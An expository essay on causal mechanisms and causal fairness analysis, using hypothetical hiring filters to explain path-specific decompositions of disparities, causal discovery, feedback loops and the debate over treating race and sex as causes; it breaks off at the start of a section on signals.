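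Always including possible mechanisms in an analysis can also lead to mistakes. In the earlier example, the employer's filter marks down group B names, and its recruiters choose half of the forms they see from each group. An analyst who "controls for" the filter by comparing only forms that passed will find that recruiters chose 50 per cent from both groups and conclude that names don't matter. Holding the filter's result fixed has removed the effect that names have through the filter. Kincaid concludes that researchers who use regression (a statistical method that estimates one variable's influence while holding others fixed) do not always need to know the mechanism, but do need to know which variables are not part of it.

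### Order, timing and interaction

People who think of causation as production reply to the sceptic that a mechanism is a system of interacting units that changes over time, not just a network of intervening variables. On this view, which Manzo and Sage describe, the units' behaviour generates the association that the statistician sees.

A variant of the hiring example shows why this might matter. Suppose the filter passes 400 of the 1,000 forms with men's names and 400 of the 1,000 with women's names. Recruiters approve half of the forms they read, whatever the name, and stop when they have filled 200 interview slots. If the filter sends the forms in mixed order, the recruiters read about 400 of them and interview about 100 people from each group. If it instead sends the highest-scoring forms first, and every form with a man's name scores higher than every form with a woman's name, the recruiters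 fill nearly every slot before they reach a woman's name. The interview rate is then about 20 per cent for men's names and about zero for women's.

The variable F has the same values in both cases, and the recruiters apply the same standard to every form they read. The gap arises because men's names are sent first and the recruiters stop before reading every form. Neither would do harm without the other. Cartwright, Pemberton and Wieten (2018), in *Mechanisms, ceteris paribus laws and covering-law explanation*, argue that the arrangement of a mechanism gives its parts features that they lack separately. Being five-hundredth in the queue is such a feature, because a form on its own has no place in a queue.

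A defender of intervening variables can add the place in the queue to the diagram. This helps, but the effect of a form's place depends on the number of slots and on how the people ahead of it fared. With k for a form's place and S for the number of slots filled so far, the process looks like this:

```
Y_k = 1 if U_k ≤ 0.50 and S_(k−1) < 200, otherwise 0
S_k = S_(k−1) + Y_k
```

U_k stands for everything about the form that matters to the recruiters, and is again spread evenly between 0 and 1. The process starts with no slots filled and applies the two equations to each form in turn. One applicant's outcome now affects the next applicant's, so a diagram with one name, one filter decision and one interview cannot represent the process.

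The production theorist is therefore right that a short list of intermediate variables, measured separately for each person, can leave out what creates the gap. But the two equations still describe causal relations, since each gives a variable as a function of its direct causes, and one can imagine intervening on the number of slots or the order of the forms. Woodward's definition also requires an "organized or structured set of parts", so it can include these equations. The production theorist's objection holds against Knight and Winship's definition as researchers commonly apply it, with a few variables per person, but it does not show that organisation is something beyond causal relations.

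The idea of production also fits poorly with causes that only remove an obstacle. Woodward gives the example of the bacterium *E. coli*, which makes enzymes for digesting lactose, the sugar in milk. A protein normally blocks the relevant genes. When lactose is present, a substance formed from it disables the protein, and the genes become active. Biologists treat this substance as part of the mechanism, even though it passes no obvious energy on to the enzymes. Woodward thinks dependence captures such cases better than any list of productive activities.

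Safeguards in hiring can work in the same way. Suppose a compliance program disables a rule that would have rejected forms with career breaks. Some applicants' interviews then depend on the program, although it never processes their forms. An account that included only the activities leading from form to interview would omit the program, and an employer relying on that account might see no risk in deleting the program.

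### Establishing a cause

Whether research needs a mechanism depends on what the mechanism is for. Ylikoski complains that people often confuse using mechanisms to explain an effect with using them to justify a causal claim. The thesis Federica Russo and Jon Williamson proposed in 2007, known as the Russo–Williamson thesis, is about justification. It holds that a causal claim typically needs evidence that the cause makes a difference to the effect and evidence of how it does so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of stomach ulcers. Statistics linked ulcers to the bacterium *H. pylori*, and other evidence showed how a bacterium could survive somewhere as hostile as the stomach.

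Philosophers have since noticed that "evidence of a mechanism" is ambiguous. It could mean the results of a particular kind of study, such as an inspection of the filter's code. The thesis is then too strong, at least as a universal rule, because the experiment with simulated users on Google gave firm evidence that the gender setting changed the adverts, although the researchers had no access to Google's software. The phrase could also mean any evidence about what links the cause to the effect. This makes the thesis more plausible, but it then requires very little, because a randomised audit already provides some evidence of this kind. If a coin toss chose the names and the interview rates differ by more than chance allows, something must connect names to interviews.

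Mechanisms can matter much more without a randomised experiment. Kincaid suggests asking how strong the other evidence for a claim is, what the claim presupposes about a mechanism, and how much is known about that mechanism. Suppose an employer's ordinary records show that women get fewer interviews, and the employer says this is because they have less experience. The records also show that the whole gap arises at the filter, and the vendor confirms that the filter ignores the section of the form on experience. The employer's explanation presupposes that the filter responds to experience, so this evidence counts heavily against it, unless other words on the form reveal experience. Kincaid adds that finding an intermediate step makes it harder to defend a hidden common cause as the explanation, because that cause must also account for the intermediate step.

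In 2004, the philosopher Daniel Steel agreed with critics that social scientists can infer causes without mechanisms. He also considered the milder claim that mechanisms help to tell causes from mere correlations, and concluded that its supporters had not adequately defended it. He proposed that researchers can learn about social mechanisms by linking together a society's norms or practices. At the employer, a rule in the staff handbook might let anyone whom an employee recommends skip the filter, and the employees, who are mostly men, might have a habit of recommending former colleagues, who are also mostly men. Together, the rule and the habit suggest a route from an applicant's sex to an interview. This partly answers Kincaid's point about evidence, because researchers can learn the rule by reading it. They still need observation to find out whether people follow the rule and how much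 difference it makes.

### Explaining an effect

The case for mechanisms is stronger when the aim is explanation. Machamer and colleagues hold that to describe the mechanism for a phenomenon is to explain it. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two kinds of explanation. An etiological explanation gives the earlier causes of an event, as when a doctor cites smoking to explain a case of lung cancer. Only the other kind, constitutive explanation, has to describe the inner workings, meaning the parts and activities that make up the phenomenon.

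If an applicant asks why she was turned down, "the form had a woman's name on it" may be a true and useful answer. This identifies what made the difference, which might be all a lawyer needs, but it does not explain to an engineer how the filter turns a name into a lower score. Goldthorpe, who would not count a cause alone as an explanation, has the engineer's kind of question in mind.

Explanation is also only one aim of research. Reiss (2007), in *Do we need mechanisms in the social sciences?*, argues that knowledge of mechanisms contributes very little at best to several important aims of social science, so looking for them is a strategy of fairly limited use. Monitoring seems to be such an aim. A regulator who wants to know whether the hiring gap is narrowing needs comparable interview rates for each year, and a detailed account of the filter would not improve those figures.

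### Predicting a new intervention

Erik Weber accepted that social scientists can in principle argue for causal claims without mechanisms, but thought they very rarely can in practice. Doing so may be easier in software audits than in most social science, because auditors can often randomise the inputs. Weber also argued that mechanisms are needed to establish that a causal claim is relevant to policy. Daniel Steel accused him of a fallacy in a 2007 rejoinder. Weber denied the charge in *Reply to Daniel Steel's "With or Without Mechanisms"* (2008), and defended his original article by saying that philosophers should draw attention to methodological problems that people forget or overlook.

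The hiring example gives Weber some support, since the audit's overall result could not show whether a name-blind filter would help. But the employer could find out without a mechanism by trying the new filter on a random half of the forms. It could also hide the names from everybody, which would remove their effect wherever it arose, if the audit was sound. So policy does not always require a mechanism, but the employer needs one to predict the result of a change that nobody has tried.

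The queue shows how much a mechanism can add. An audit at the employer with 200 slots would find rates of about 20 per cent for men's names and almost zero for women's. With 400 slots, the gap would vanish, because the recruiters would read all 800 forms that passed the filter and approve about 200 from each group. Yet most people who saw only the first result would infer that the recruiters were strongly biased. The equations predict how the gap changes with the number of slots because they include that number. One could not predict the change from the measured effect of the name, however precise, or from the fact that names act through the place in the queue.

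People can often use familiar interventions with much less knowledge. Cartwright and colleagues point out that anyone can grow an oak by planting an acorn and giving it warmth, water and light, without knowing how acorns work. People learn markers that identify the right kind of system and cautions about what might damage it. A personnel manager might know that hiding names closed the gap at five branches that use version 3 of the filter. The version number is the marker, and a warning not to retrain the software could be the caution. This is enough for the manager to hide names at a sixth branch with version 3, but not to predict whether doing so would work with version 4.

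### Carrying a result to a new place

Suppose a second employer wants to know whether the first employer's audit applies to it. The audit's result applies if the two employers are alike in the ways that matter causally, but establishing this seems to require the knowledge of the second employer that the audit was supposed to supply. Steel calls this problem the extrapolator's circle. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Steel's solution is comparative process tracing. Researchers who know the mechanism in one place can concentrate on key similarities with the other place instead of comparing every part of the mechanism.

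Suppose the first employer is the one whose filter passes 60 per cent of the A forms and 40 per cent of the B forms, while its recruiters ignore names. The second employer uses the same filter, but its recruiters choose a quarter of the forms they see instead of half. If they ignore names too, its interview rates will be 15 and 10 per cent. The gap is then five points instead of ten, but group B's rate is still two-thirds of group A's. An auditor who had only the first employer's overall result would not have known whether to expect the gap or the ratio to stay the same. If the first employer's gap had instead come from recruiters reacting to names, the shared filter would be no reason to expect any gap at the second.

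The prediction depends on the assumptions that the filter treats names the same way at both employers and that the second employer's recruiters ignore names. The first assumption could be false if the vendor retrains the filter on each customer's past hires, even if the product's name stays the same. Once the second employer is using the filter, it can submit forms with random names and measure the effect directly. It can't do this before buying the filter, so a comparison of mechanisms may be the best evidence available at that stage.

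## How far causal diagrams explain a disparity

An employer who knows that applicants' names affect who gets interviews may still ask how much of the effect comes from the filter and how much from the recruiters. Causal fairness researchers answer such questions by drawing a diagram and dividing the disparity among its arrows. They often say that this describes the mechanisms, which is a stronger claim than it sounds.

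One of the best-known causal criteria doesn't divide anything. Matt Kusner and three colleagues proposed counterfactual fairness in 2017. A decision about a person meets this criterion if it would have been the same had the person's protected attribute been different, along with everything the attribute influences. With u for all the background factors that make up one individual, the condition is:

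```
Y_x(u) = Y_x'(u)   for every individual u and all values x and x' of the attribute
```

A form that would get an interview under a man's name but not under a woman's violates the condition. But suppose the filter would reject a form under a woman's name and pass it under a man's, and the recruiters would then reject it. The applicant is rejected either way, so the decision satisfies the condition even though the filter's result depended on the name.

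Plečko and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Fairness Analysis*, argue that the original definition is ambiguous because it could apply to a single individual or to everyone who shares certain recorded characteristics. They also prove that no one can determine the effect on a single individual from data on past decisions, even with a correct diagram, except in trivial cases such as a diagram with no path from the attribute to the outcome. Their own framework therefore relies mostly on averages.

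### Direct, indirect and spurious effects

Plečko and Bareinboim split the gap between two groups into three parts. The direct effect goes straight from the attribute to the outcome, as when recruiters react to a name. The indirect effect goes through variables that the attribute influences, called mediators, such as the filter's decision. Both are path-specific effects. The spurious effect comes from confounding, such as the difference in experience between the men's and women's forms.

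At the employer in the first example, 20 per cent of the men's forms and 12 per cent of the women's led to interviews, and the women's forms would have had a rate of 15 per cent under men's names. Suppose that their rate would have been 14 per cent if the recruiters had seen men's names but the filter had still read women's names. Then:

```
direct effect     DE = 0.14 − 0.12 =  0.02
indirect effect   IE = 0.14 − 0.15 = −0.01
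spurious effect   SE = 0.15 − 0.20 = −0.05

gap = DE − IE − SE = 0.02 + 0.01 + 0.05 = 0.08
```

So the recruiters' reaction to names accounts for two of the eight points, the filter for one and confounding for five. In general, with x0 for women, x1 for men and W for the mediators, the formulas are:

```
DE = P(y_{x1, W_x0} | x0) − P(y_x0 | x0)
IE = P(y_{x1, W_x0} | x0) − P(y_x1 | x0)
SE = P(y_x1 | x0) − P(y_x1 | x1)

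P(y | x1) − P(y | x0) = DE − IE − SE
```

The subscripts show the hypothetical change, and the symbol after the bar shows which group's forms are changed. The minus signs are easy to misread because DE measures a change from a woman's name to a man's, while IE and SE compare in the opposite direction, from men to women. A negative IE therefore adds to the men's advantage.

The split also depends on which change comes first. In the randomised experiment, the filter passed 40 per cent of men's names and 30 per cent of women's, and recruiters chose 50 and 40 per cent of the forms they saw. Starting with women's names, showing recruiters a man's name instead raises the interview rate from 12 to 15 per cent, and then giving the filter a man's name adds the other five points. In the opposite order, the filter and the recruiters account for four points each. Both calculations are correct. The interview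 rate is the product of the rates at the two stages, so one point of the gap arises only when both names change, and it is credited to whichever stage is changed second. A paper that attributes three eighths of the gap to recruiters should therefore also report the order.

An average direct effect can be zero at an employer that discriminates. In one of Plečko and Bareinboim's examples, a start-up is 20 percentage points less likely to hire a young woman than a comparable young man, and 20 points less likely to hire an older man than a comparable older woman. With equal numbers of young and older applicants, the two biases cancel in the average, but they show up when the analyst looks at each age group separately. The average direct effect among the women, who tend to be younger, is 3.6 points.

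The law is one reason to separate these effects. Plečko and Bareinboim connect the direct effect to disparate treatment, which in United States law means treating someone differently because of a protected attribute. Disparate impact, in which a neutral-looking practice has unequal results, can also involve the indirect and spurious effects. An employer may be able to defend some of these effects as necessary to the business. A tutorial with the same title, Bareinboim and Plecko's *Causal Fairness Analysis* (2022), gives the example of a jury that accepts salary differences due to education but not those due to gender or age. The jury can use the calculation to see how large each part is, but it still has to decide which parts to accept.

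### What the arrows contain

Plečko and Bareinboim use "mechanism" to mean the function that determines a variable's value, such as the filter's equation in the hiring model. They assume that each function stays the same unless someone intervenes on it.

A function in a causal model describes less than an account of parts, activities and organisation does. A neural network, a list of rules and a clerk could all have the same function if they approved the same forms. An arrow gives even less information than a function, because it means only that one variable may depend on another. A missing arrow is a firm assumption, because it rules out a direct influence.

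Plečko and Bareinboim use a dispute over admissions to the University of California, Berkeley, to show why the functions matter. In their data, men's admission rate was 14 points higher than women's. They give two simplified models that would produce this gap. In one, 70 per cent of men and 50 per cent of women apply to science departments, which admit 80 per cent of applicants, while the other departments admit 10 per cent. Nobody who decides on admissions looks at gender, and the gap is (0.7 − 0.5) × (0.8 − 0.1) = 0.14. In the other model, department makes no difference to admission and the university favours men by 14 points. Both models are compatible with the same diagram, which has arrows from gender to department, from department to admission and from gender to admission.

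Admission rates for each department would show which model is right. But even the first model doesn't explain why fewer women apply to science departments. It includes the 20-point difference but not the schools, families or careers advice that might produce it. In *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness*, Loftus, Russell and colleagues (2018) argue that people could still judge the outcome unfair because applicants do not choose the gender norms they grow up with.

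Drawing every arrow would be hard in most real cases, so Plečko and Bareinboim offer a template, the standard fairness model. The analyst sorts the variables into four groups:

- **X:** the protected attribute.
- **Z:** confounders, which are associated with X but not caused by it.
- **W:** mediators, which X may influence.
- **Y:** the outcome.

```
X → W → Y
X → Y
X ↔ Z
Z → W
Z → Y
```

The double arrow means that X and Z may share causes outside the model. For COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, X is race, Z contains age and sex, W contains juvenile offences, prior offences and the degree of the charge, and Y is the prediction. In the data that Plečko and Bareinboim use, the tool classified non-white people as high-risk nine percentage points more often than white people.

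An analyst using the template doesn't have to specify the arrows inside Z or inside W, because they don't affect the average effects. For example, the analyst can put juvenile and prior offences in W without deciding how one influences the other. But if biased policing raised the number of prior offences on record, the template would include the result in the indirect effect without showing that policing contributed to it.

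### What the split assumes

To calculate a direct or indirect effect, the analyst needs the outcome in a mixed situation, in which the recruiters respond to a man's name and the filter to a woman's. Ordinary records contain no such cases. Under the standard fairness model, the analyst can combine records from both groups instead:

```
P(y_{x1, W_x0} | x0) = sum over z and w of  P(y | x1, z, w) × P(w | x0, z) × P(z | x0)
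```

The randomised experiment has no confounders to adjust for, so the formula multiplies the recruiters' rate for men's names (0.50) by the filter's rate for women's names (0.30), which gives 15 per cent.

The formula works only if no unmeasured factor connects the groups of variables in ways the diagram omits. Assigning names at random does not guarantee this, because the filter's decision and the interview may still share hidden causes. Plečko and Bareinboim illustrate the problem with two models whose indirect effects are 28 and 4 per cent. The models are meant to produce the same data, but their printed equations would not, because they imply different overall gaps, of 38 and 24 points. The problem is still real, as a hiring example shows.

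Suppose an audit finds that the filter passes 400 of 1,000 forms with men's names and 300 of 1,000 with women's names, and that recruiters then choose half of each group for interviews, or 200 and 150 respectively. According to the formula, the filter accounts for the whole five-percentage-point gap in interview rates and the recruiters for none of it.

Now suppose some forms are stronger than others in a way nobody recorded. The filter passes 300 strong forms and 100 weak ones under men's names, but only the same 300 strong forms under women's names. Recruiters choose 60 per cent of the strong forms and 20 per cent of the weak ones under men's names, which again gives 200 interviews. They choose 50 per cent of the strong forms under women's names, which again gives 150. If the recruiters had seen men's names on those 300 strong forms, they would have chosen 180. So the recruiters account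 for three of the five points and the filter for two, although the audit's records are the same as before. An auditor could discover this by recording the strength of each form.

Another assumption is harder to check because it concerns two situations that cannot both happen. Among forms with the same confounders, what recruiters would choose under a man's name must be unrelated to what the filter would choose under a woman's name. Plečko (2026), in *Causal Bias Detection in Generative Artificial Intelligence*, uses this independence to prove that the formula is valid.

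In the table, recruiters at both employers would choose 40 per cent of forms under women's names, whatever the filter did with them. The employers differ only in which forms their recruiters would choose under men's names.

| Filter's decision on the form | Number of forms | Chosen under men's names, first employer | Chosen under men's names, second employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes under either name | 300 | 150 | 180 |
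| Passes only under a man's name | 100 | 50 | 20 |
| Fails under either name | 600 | 300 | 300 |

An experimenter could put one name on each form, record what happens at both stages and even send the rejected forms on to the recruiters, and both employers would give the same results. With men's names, 400 forms would pass the filter, and recruiters would choose 200 of those and half of the 600 that failed. With women's names, 300 would pass and recruiters would choose 120 of those. But if the filter read women's names and the recruiters then saw men's, the first employer would interview 150 people and the second 180. The recruiters therefore account for three of the eight points at the first employer and six at the second.

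The second employer is odd, since its recruiters like borderline forms less than forms that the filter would always reject. An analyst could reasonably guess that a real employer is more like the first, but that would be a judgement about how recruiters behave, not a finding from the experiment.

The mixed situation can be created when the attribute is a name on a form. Someone could change the name after the filter has read it and before the recruiters see it, and then count the interviews. Plečko and Bareinboim describe this situation as impossible to create in the real world, which is too pessimistic for names but right for many other attributes. For example, nobody can arrange for an applicant to have gone through school as a woman and then attend the interview as someone who has always been a man.

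Loftus and colleagues acknowledge that different equations can imply the same results for every experiment but different conclusions about what would have happened to the same person under two conditions. Statisticians have traditionally tried to avoid quantities that depend on such differences. Loftus and colleagues think fairness research needs these quantities anyway, because statements about fairness to an individual usually compare what happened to a person with what would have happened otherwise.

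Plečko and Bareinboim prove that all these assumptions together let an analyst estimate average effects for everyone, for women, or for women of a certain age, but generally not for people selected by a mediator or by the outcome. An employer could learn the average direct effect on women over 50, but not the effect on the women the filter rejected, even though those women may be the ones asking about it.

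### Learning the arrows from data

Carey and Wu (2022) note in *The Fairness Field Guide* that researchers can study effects along different paths because they often assume the complete causal diagram. They can instead use causal discovery, in which a program infers the diagram's arrows from patterns in the data.

*Causal Humility* tried three discovery procedures on the Adult dataset, which comes from a US census and records whether people earn more than $50,000 a year. PC removes the link between two variables if their association disappears when others are held constant, then determines the direction of as many remaining links as it can. GES searches for the diagram that scores best on a measure of fit. FCI resembles PC but allows for hidden common causes, so it leaves more directions undecided.

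| Procedure | Paths to salary |
|---|---|
| PC | A direct arrow from sex, and several indirect paths from sex through marital status, household relationship, type of employer and weekly hours |
| GES | A direct path from sex, but no directed path from race |
| FCI | A fully directed path from marital status, but none from sex, race or age |

GES found no path from race to salary among the variables in this dataset. An analyst who used only GES would not have enough evidence to conclude that race does not affect salary. The dataset does not directly record discrimination, inherited wealth or unequal access to education, so no procedure could have drawn paths through them.

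The three results do not deserve equal weight. FCI reaches no conclusion about sex partly because it is more cautious, and a missing arrow in a GES diagram is a different kind of result from a link whose direction FCI could not determine. Background knowledge could also resolve some of the disagreement; for example, an analyst could specify that nothing else in the dataset causes a person's age. *Causal Humility* offers the comparison as an illustration and does not claim that the three diagrams are equally plausible. The comparison still shows that data alone did not supply the diagram that the decomposition needs.

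### A filter that learns from recruiters

A correct diagram of one round of hiring can still miss where the disparity came from. In worlds 1 and 2, the bias stayed at one stage, but in world 3 it spreads from the recruiters to the filter. Recruiters always choose 50 per cent of the group A forms they see and 45 per cent of the group B forms. The filter starts out neutral, passing 60 per cent of each group, but the vendor retrains it on the recruiters' choices after every round. Each retraining multiplies the filter's pass rate for group B by 0.9, because recruiters choose B forms at 0.9 times the rate for A forms.

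| Round | Filter passes (A / B) | Recruiters choose (A / B) | Interview rates (A / B) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% / 60% | 50% / 45% | 30.0% / 27.0% | 3.0 |
| 2 | 60% / 54% | 50% / 45% | 30.0% / 24.3% | 5.7 |
| 3 | 60% / 48.6% | 50% / 45% | 30.0% / 21.9% | 8.1 |
| 4 | 60% / 43.7% | 50% / 45% | 30.0% / 19.7% | 10.3 |

Suppose an auditor correctly measures both stages in round 4. Making the recruiters treat the groups equally would remove about 2.2 points of that round's gap, and making the filter do so would remove 7.3. The remaining 0.8 points would disappear only if the employer did both. The filter therefore accounts for most of the gap in round 4, but all of its bias came from the recruiters. If they had treated the groups equally from the start, there would have been no gap in any round.

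The history matters for choosing a remedy. Restoring the original filter without correcting the recruiters cuts the gap to 3.0 points, but the gap returns to 10.3 three rounds later. Correcting only the recruiters in round 4 leaves the gap at 8.1 points indefinitely, because the retrained filter keeps the pass rate it has already learned. A lasting solution requires correcting both, although an employer reading the auditor's figures might conclude that replacing the filter is enough.

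The recruiters' choices influence the filter, and the filter influences which forms the recruiters see. Loftus and colleagues mention a similar loop in police stops, but their definition of a causal diagram doesn't allow arrows to lead from a variable back to itself. Treating the filter as a single function across rounds also violates Plečko and Bareinboim's assumption that functions stay the same, because the filter's treatment of group B changes every time the vendor retrains it.

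A defender of diagrams can reply that the loop disappears once each round has its own variables. The recruiters' choices in round 1 influence the filter in round 2, and so on, and no arrow goes backwards in time. With b for the filter's pass rate for group B, and r_A and r_B for the rates at which recruiters choose from each group, the missing equation is:

```
b_1 = 0.60
b_(t+1) = b_t × r_B / r_A
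```

This reply is correct. In the longer diagram, setting r_B equal to r_A in every round removes the entire 10.3-point gap, so by this calculation the recruiters account for all of it. A structural causal model can represent everything about world 3.

But the analyst must already know the retraining rule to write that equation. Data from round 4 do not contain it, and even complete data from all four rounds leave it uncertain. The same figures would arise if the vendor's software cut group B's pass rate by a tenth each round for an unrelated reason, such as a faulty update. If the employer corrects the recruiters in round 4, the gap that round will be 8.1 points under either explanation. In round 5 it will stay at 8.1 if the filter learns from the recruiters, but rise to 10.3 if the cut is automatic. The analyst could tell which explanation is right by trying the correction or by finding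 out how the vendor retrains the filter. Once the analyst knows the rule, a diagram is a good way to work out its consequences.

### The functions inside a generative model

The filter in these examples adds only one function to the hiring process, which determines who passes. A language model that writes about people can add many more. When asked for a story about a 24-year-old woman, it may invent her education, income and habits, introducing its own relationships between all these traits. Plečko developed a method to separate the causal path of a disparity from the functions that the model has replaced.

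Plečko starts with survey data and replaces the real-world functions with a language model's in stages. The model first generates only the outcome, then the mediators as well, and finally every variable, including the protected attribute and the confounders. At each stage he estimates the direct, indirect and spurious effects, which gives nine effects for each model and dataset. To collect the data, he asks the model for a short story about a person with certain known characteristics, and a second language model extracts the characteristics that the first one invented. A human reader checked 140 items, found 4.9 per cent inconclusive and agreed with the second model on 96.4 per cent of the rest.

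Plečko applied this to ten open-weight models (models whose trained parameters are public) and three US surveys from 2023, with 8,192 people from each. The outcomes were monthly marijuana use, diabetes and earning less than $50,000 a year. He reports that the models reversed between 7 and 44 per cent of the effects that put the protected group at a disadvantage in the real data, and enlarged between 15 and 44 per cent of them, depending on the model. Models from the same developer were no more alike than chance would predict.

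Those percentages probably overstate how often the models contradict reality. Three of the nine real-world effects were too small to distinguish from zero, including an indirect effect of 0.2 points, plus or minus 0.7, on marijuana use. A change of sign in an effect like that may just be noise.

The results for individual models are more informative. In the survey, the direct effect of belonging to a minority (Black or Hispanic) on marijuana use was negative, but it became positive when Google's Gemma 3 27B supplied some of the functions:

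| What Gemma generates | Direct effect, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Nothing (survey data) | −3.8 ± 1.8 |
| Marijuana use | −1.8 ± 2.7 |
| Marijuana use, education and income | +4.3 ± 2.9 |
| Everything, including race, age and sex | −1.0 ± 8.3 |

The largest clear change, of 6.1 points, came when Gemma began to generate people's education and income. The direct effect excludes the path through education and income, but it is an average, so a different mix of people can still change it if race makes more difference at some levels of education and income than at others. Plečko concludes that Gemma has encoded a stereotype about minorities and marijuana. The third row supports this, but the last does not, because its margin of error is too wide to establish even the direction of the effect. The evidence is therefore much stronger when Gemma completes a description that starts from a real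 person's race, age and sex than when it generates the whole person.

Unlike an ordinary decomposition, the method shows which functions account for a change in each effect. For Qwen 3.5 27B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, these functions differed between the direct and indirect effects. In the survey, minorities had a higher risk of diabetes through both the direct path (5.7 points) and the indirect path (2.7 points). When Qwen generated every variable, both effects reversed, to −1.8 and −6.3 points. When Qwen generated only the diabetes diagnosis, the direct effect fell to about zero and the indirect effect barely changed. The indirect effect fell to about zero when Qwen also generated education, income, weight and exercise, and turned strongly negative only when Qwen generated race, age and sex too.

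That would help an engineer decide which of Qwen's outputs to examine first, but it does not explain how the network turns a description of a person into a diagnosis, or which training texts led it to do so. Plečko also had to assume the standard fairness model for each survey. He replaced the functions in only one order, because the other orders required estimating complicated relationships from limited real data. The estimated effects could be the same whether Qwen understates the link between race and diabetes because its training texts rarely mention it or because it was later trained to avoid connecting race with illness. Better texts might help in the first case but might not in the second.

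## Whether race and sex can be treated as separate causes

To split a disparity into direct and indirect effects, an analyst has to treat race or sex as a variable separate from the schooling, income and job choices it affects in the causal diagram. Some philosophers and social scientists deny that race and sex can be separated from these things. If they are right, it is unclear what it even means to ask whether sex made a difference.

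### What modularity requires

Modularity, which Woodward requires of mechanisms in general, means that one causal link can change while the others stay as they are. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, ask what it implies about sex, and they start from the dispute over admissions at Berkeley. The university accepted 44 per cent of the men who applied to its graduate school and 35 per cent of the women. Within departments the gap vanished, because women more often applied to departments with many applicants for each place. With S for sex, D for department and A for admission, Pearl's diagram of the case amounts to two equations:

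```
D = f(S)
A = g(S, D)
```

To find the direct effect of sex in the maths department, an analyst imagines sending every applicant to maths and then changing the sex on every form. The first step overrides f. Modularity is the assumption that this leaves g unchanged, so the people choosing maths students would treat a woman's application just as they do now, when more men than women apply.

### The argument against separate causes

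Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think this assumption fails for sex and race. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An arrow stands for a causal link between two distinct things, and modularity lets an analyst change that link and leave the rest alone.
2. Arrows from sex to department and career goals therefore imply that sex is a trait that would keep its meaning and its other effects even if women and men chose the same departments and careers.
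3. But sex as a social status partly consists of such patterns. Being a woman in a society includes being someone whom others steer towards some careers and away from others.
4. Changing what a category consists of changes the category, so nobody can assume that it would go on having the same effects.
5. The diagram therefore presents parts of sex as if they were its effects, and the line between direct and indirect effects does not show where discrimination begins.

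The third premise relies on the difference between causal and constitutive relations. A causal relation links separate things over time, as when a thrown rock breaks a window. A constitutive relation holds at a single moment between a thing and whatever makes it the kind of thing it is. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's main example is religion. John may be Catholic because his parents raised him as one, which is a causal explanation, or because of what he believes and does, which is a constitutive one. Suppose an analyst draws a causal arrow from "Catholic" to "Sunday Mass" and intervenes so that all Catholics attend a synagogue on Saturdays instead. Under modularity, "Catholic" would still mean what it means today and have all its other effects.

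This objection differs from Holland's, which is that nobody can assign people a race or a sex. Pearl answers such practical objections by saying that an intervention only has to make sense in theory. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that the problem is in the theory itself. If a chemist removes a hydrogen atom from a water molecule, what remains is not water, and there is no reason to expect it to behave like water.

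To argue that sex is like Catholicism in this respect, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann ask the reader to imagine an admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes because her childhood bully had them. She is being irrational and unkind, but she isn't doing what a sexist officer does, because attached earlobes mean nothing in our society. If everyone steered people with attached earlobes away from maths, rejecting them would be much more like sex discrimination. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann conclude that a sex group must be more than a set of people who share a bodily trait.

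The example shows that social patterns help explain why sex discrimination is a special wrong, but those patterns may not have to be part of sex. A long history of bad treatment could make a rejection worse even if sex were only a bodily trait and the bad treatment one of its effects. Someone who draws causal diagrams could accept the whole moral point and still draw arrows from sex to the social patterns.

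Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that a particular Catholic can skip Mass and remain a Catholic. Similarly, a woman who applies to study maths is still a woman, even if the overall pattern of applications is part of what "woman" means. One applicant's choice of department can therefore be an effect of how people have treated her as a woman. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann answer that researchers care about individual cases only for what they reveal about general relations. Their argument is therefore strongest against imagined worlds in which women and men apply to maths at equal rates, and weakest against changing the name on a single application form.

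### Naming the cause

Suppose an employer's filter rejects every application that shows a career break, and its recruiters ignore names and interview a fifth of the remaining applicants. Breaks appear on 100 of 1,000 men's applications and 400 of 1,000 women's. The employer interviews 180 men (18 per cent) and 120 women (12 per cent).

Did sex make a difference? In a standard diagram, sex affects career breaks and career breaks affect interviews, so the direct effect of sex is zero and the indirect effect is six points. An audit that changed only the names would find nothing. But suppose women take these breaks because their families and employers expect them to. On Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's view, facing that expectation may be part of what being a woman is in that society, and then the filter acts on sex itself. (They add that acting on part of a category isn't always wrong, and that deciding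 when it is takes a moral theory.)

An auditor cannot establish that sex has an effect and leave the question of how for later, because saying what "sex" refers to already requires some account of the practices through which it works. Hu (2026), in *Racial difference and difference-making*, describes the same tension for race. Most scholars now define race partly by the social differences that go with it, but a cause is supposed to make a difference when all else is equal.

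However, the account needed to name the cause is only a small part of an explanation. An auditor who decides that career breaks count as part of sex still doesn't know whether the filter or the recruiters reject applicants who have taken them, or whether somebody wrote that rule or the software learned it.

### Perceptions and bundles

One reply is to study the effects of perceived race and sex instead of race and sex themselves. Greiner and Rubin (2011), in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, argue that researchers can in principle manipulate these perceptions. Studying perceptions also fixes when the "treatment" happens, which matters because an analyst should not adjust for anything the treatment has already changed.

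This suits an audit, in which the recruiter learns an applicant's sex or race from the form, but it doesn't work for the rest of the diagram. Weinberger (2023) points out in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination* that race can also affect hiring through past discrimination that kept an applicant from gaining qualifications. The current recruiter's perceptions played no part in that discrimination.

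*Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'* (Sen and Wasow, 2016) keeps race but divides it into elements. *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks' featured on Vox* (Wasow, 2015) lists skin colour, neighbourhood, language and socioeconomic status among them. Researchers can then expose people to a racial cue, such as a name, or compare members of one racial group who differ in a changeable element. The second design would work well on the career-break filter. Comparing women's forms with and without a break would show that a break reduces the chance of an interview from 20 per cent to zero.

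That is a sound estimate of what a career break does, but it does not show how much of the effect should count as an effect of sex. Weinberger criticizes the bundle view along these lines, arguing that Sen and Wasow don't say what puts an element in the bundle or how the elements relate to the whole. Weinberger also thinks they misdescribe audits, because a name is evidence of someone's race, not part of it.

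### Changing the signal

Weinberger's own account keeps the category and its signal apart:

```
category (race) → signal (name) → outcome (interview)
```

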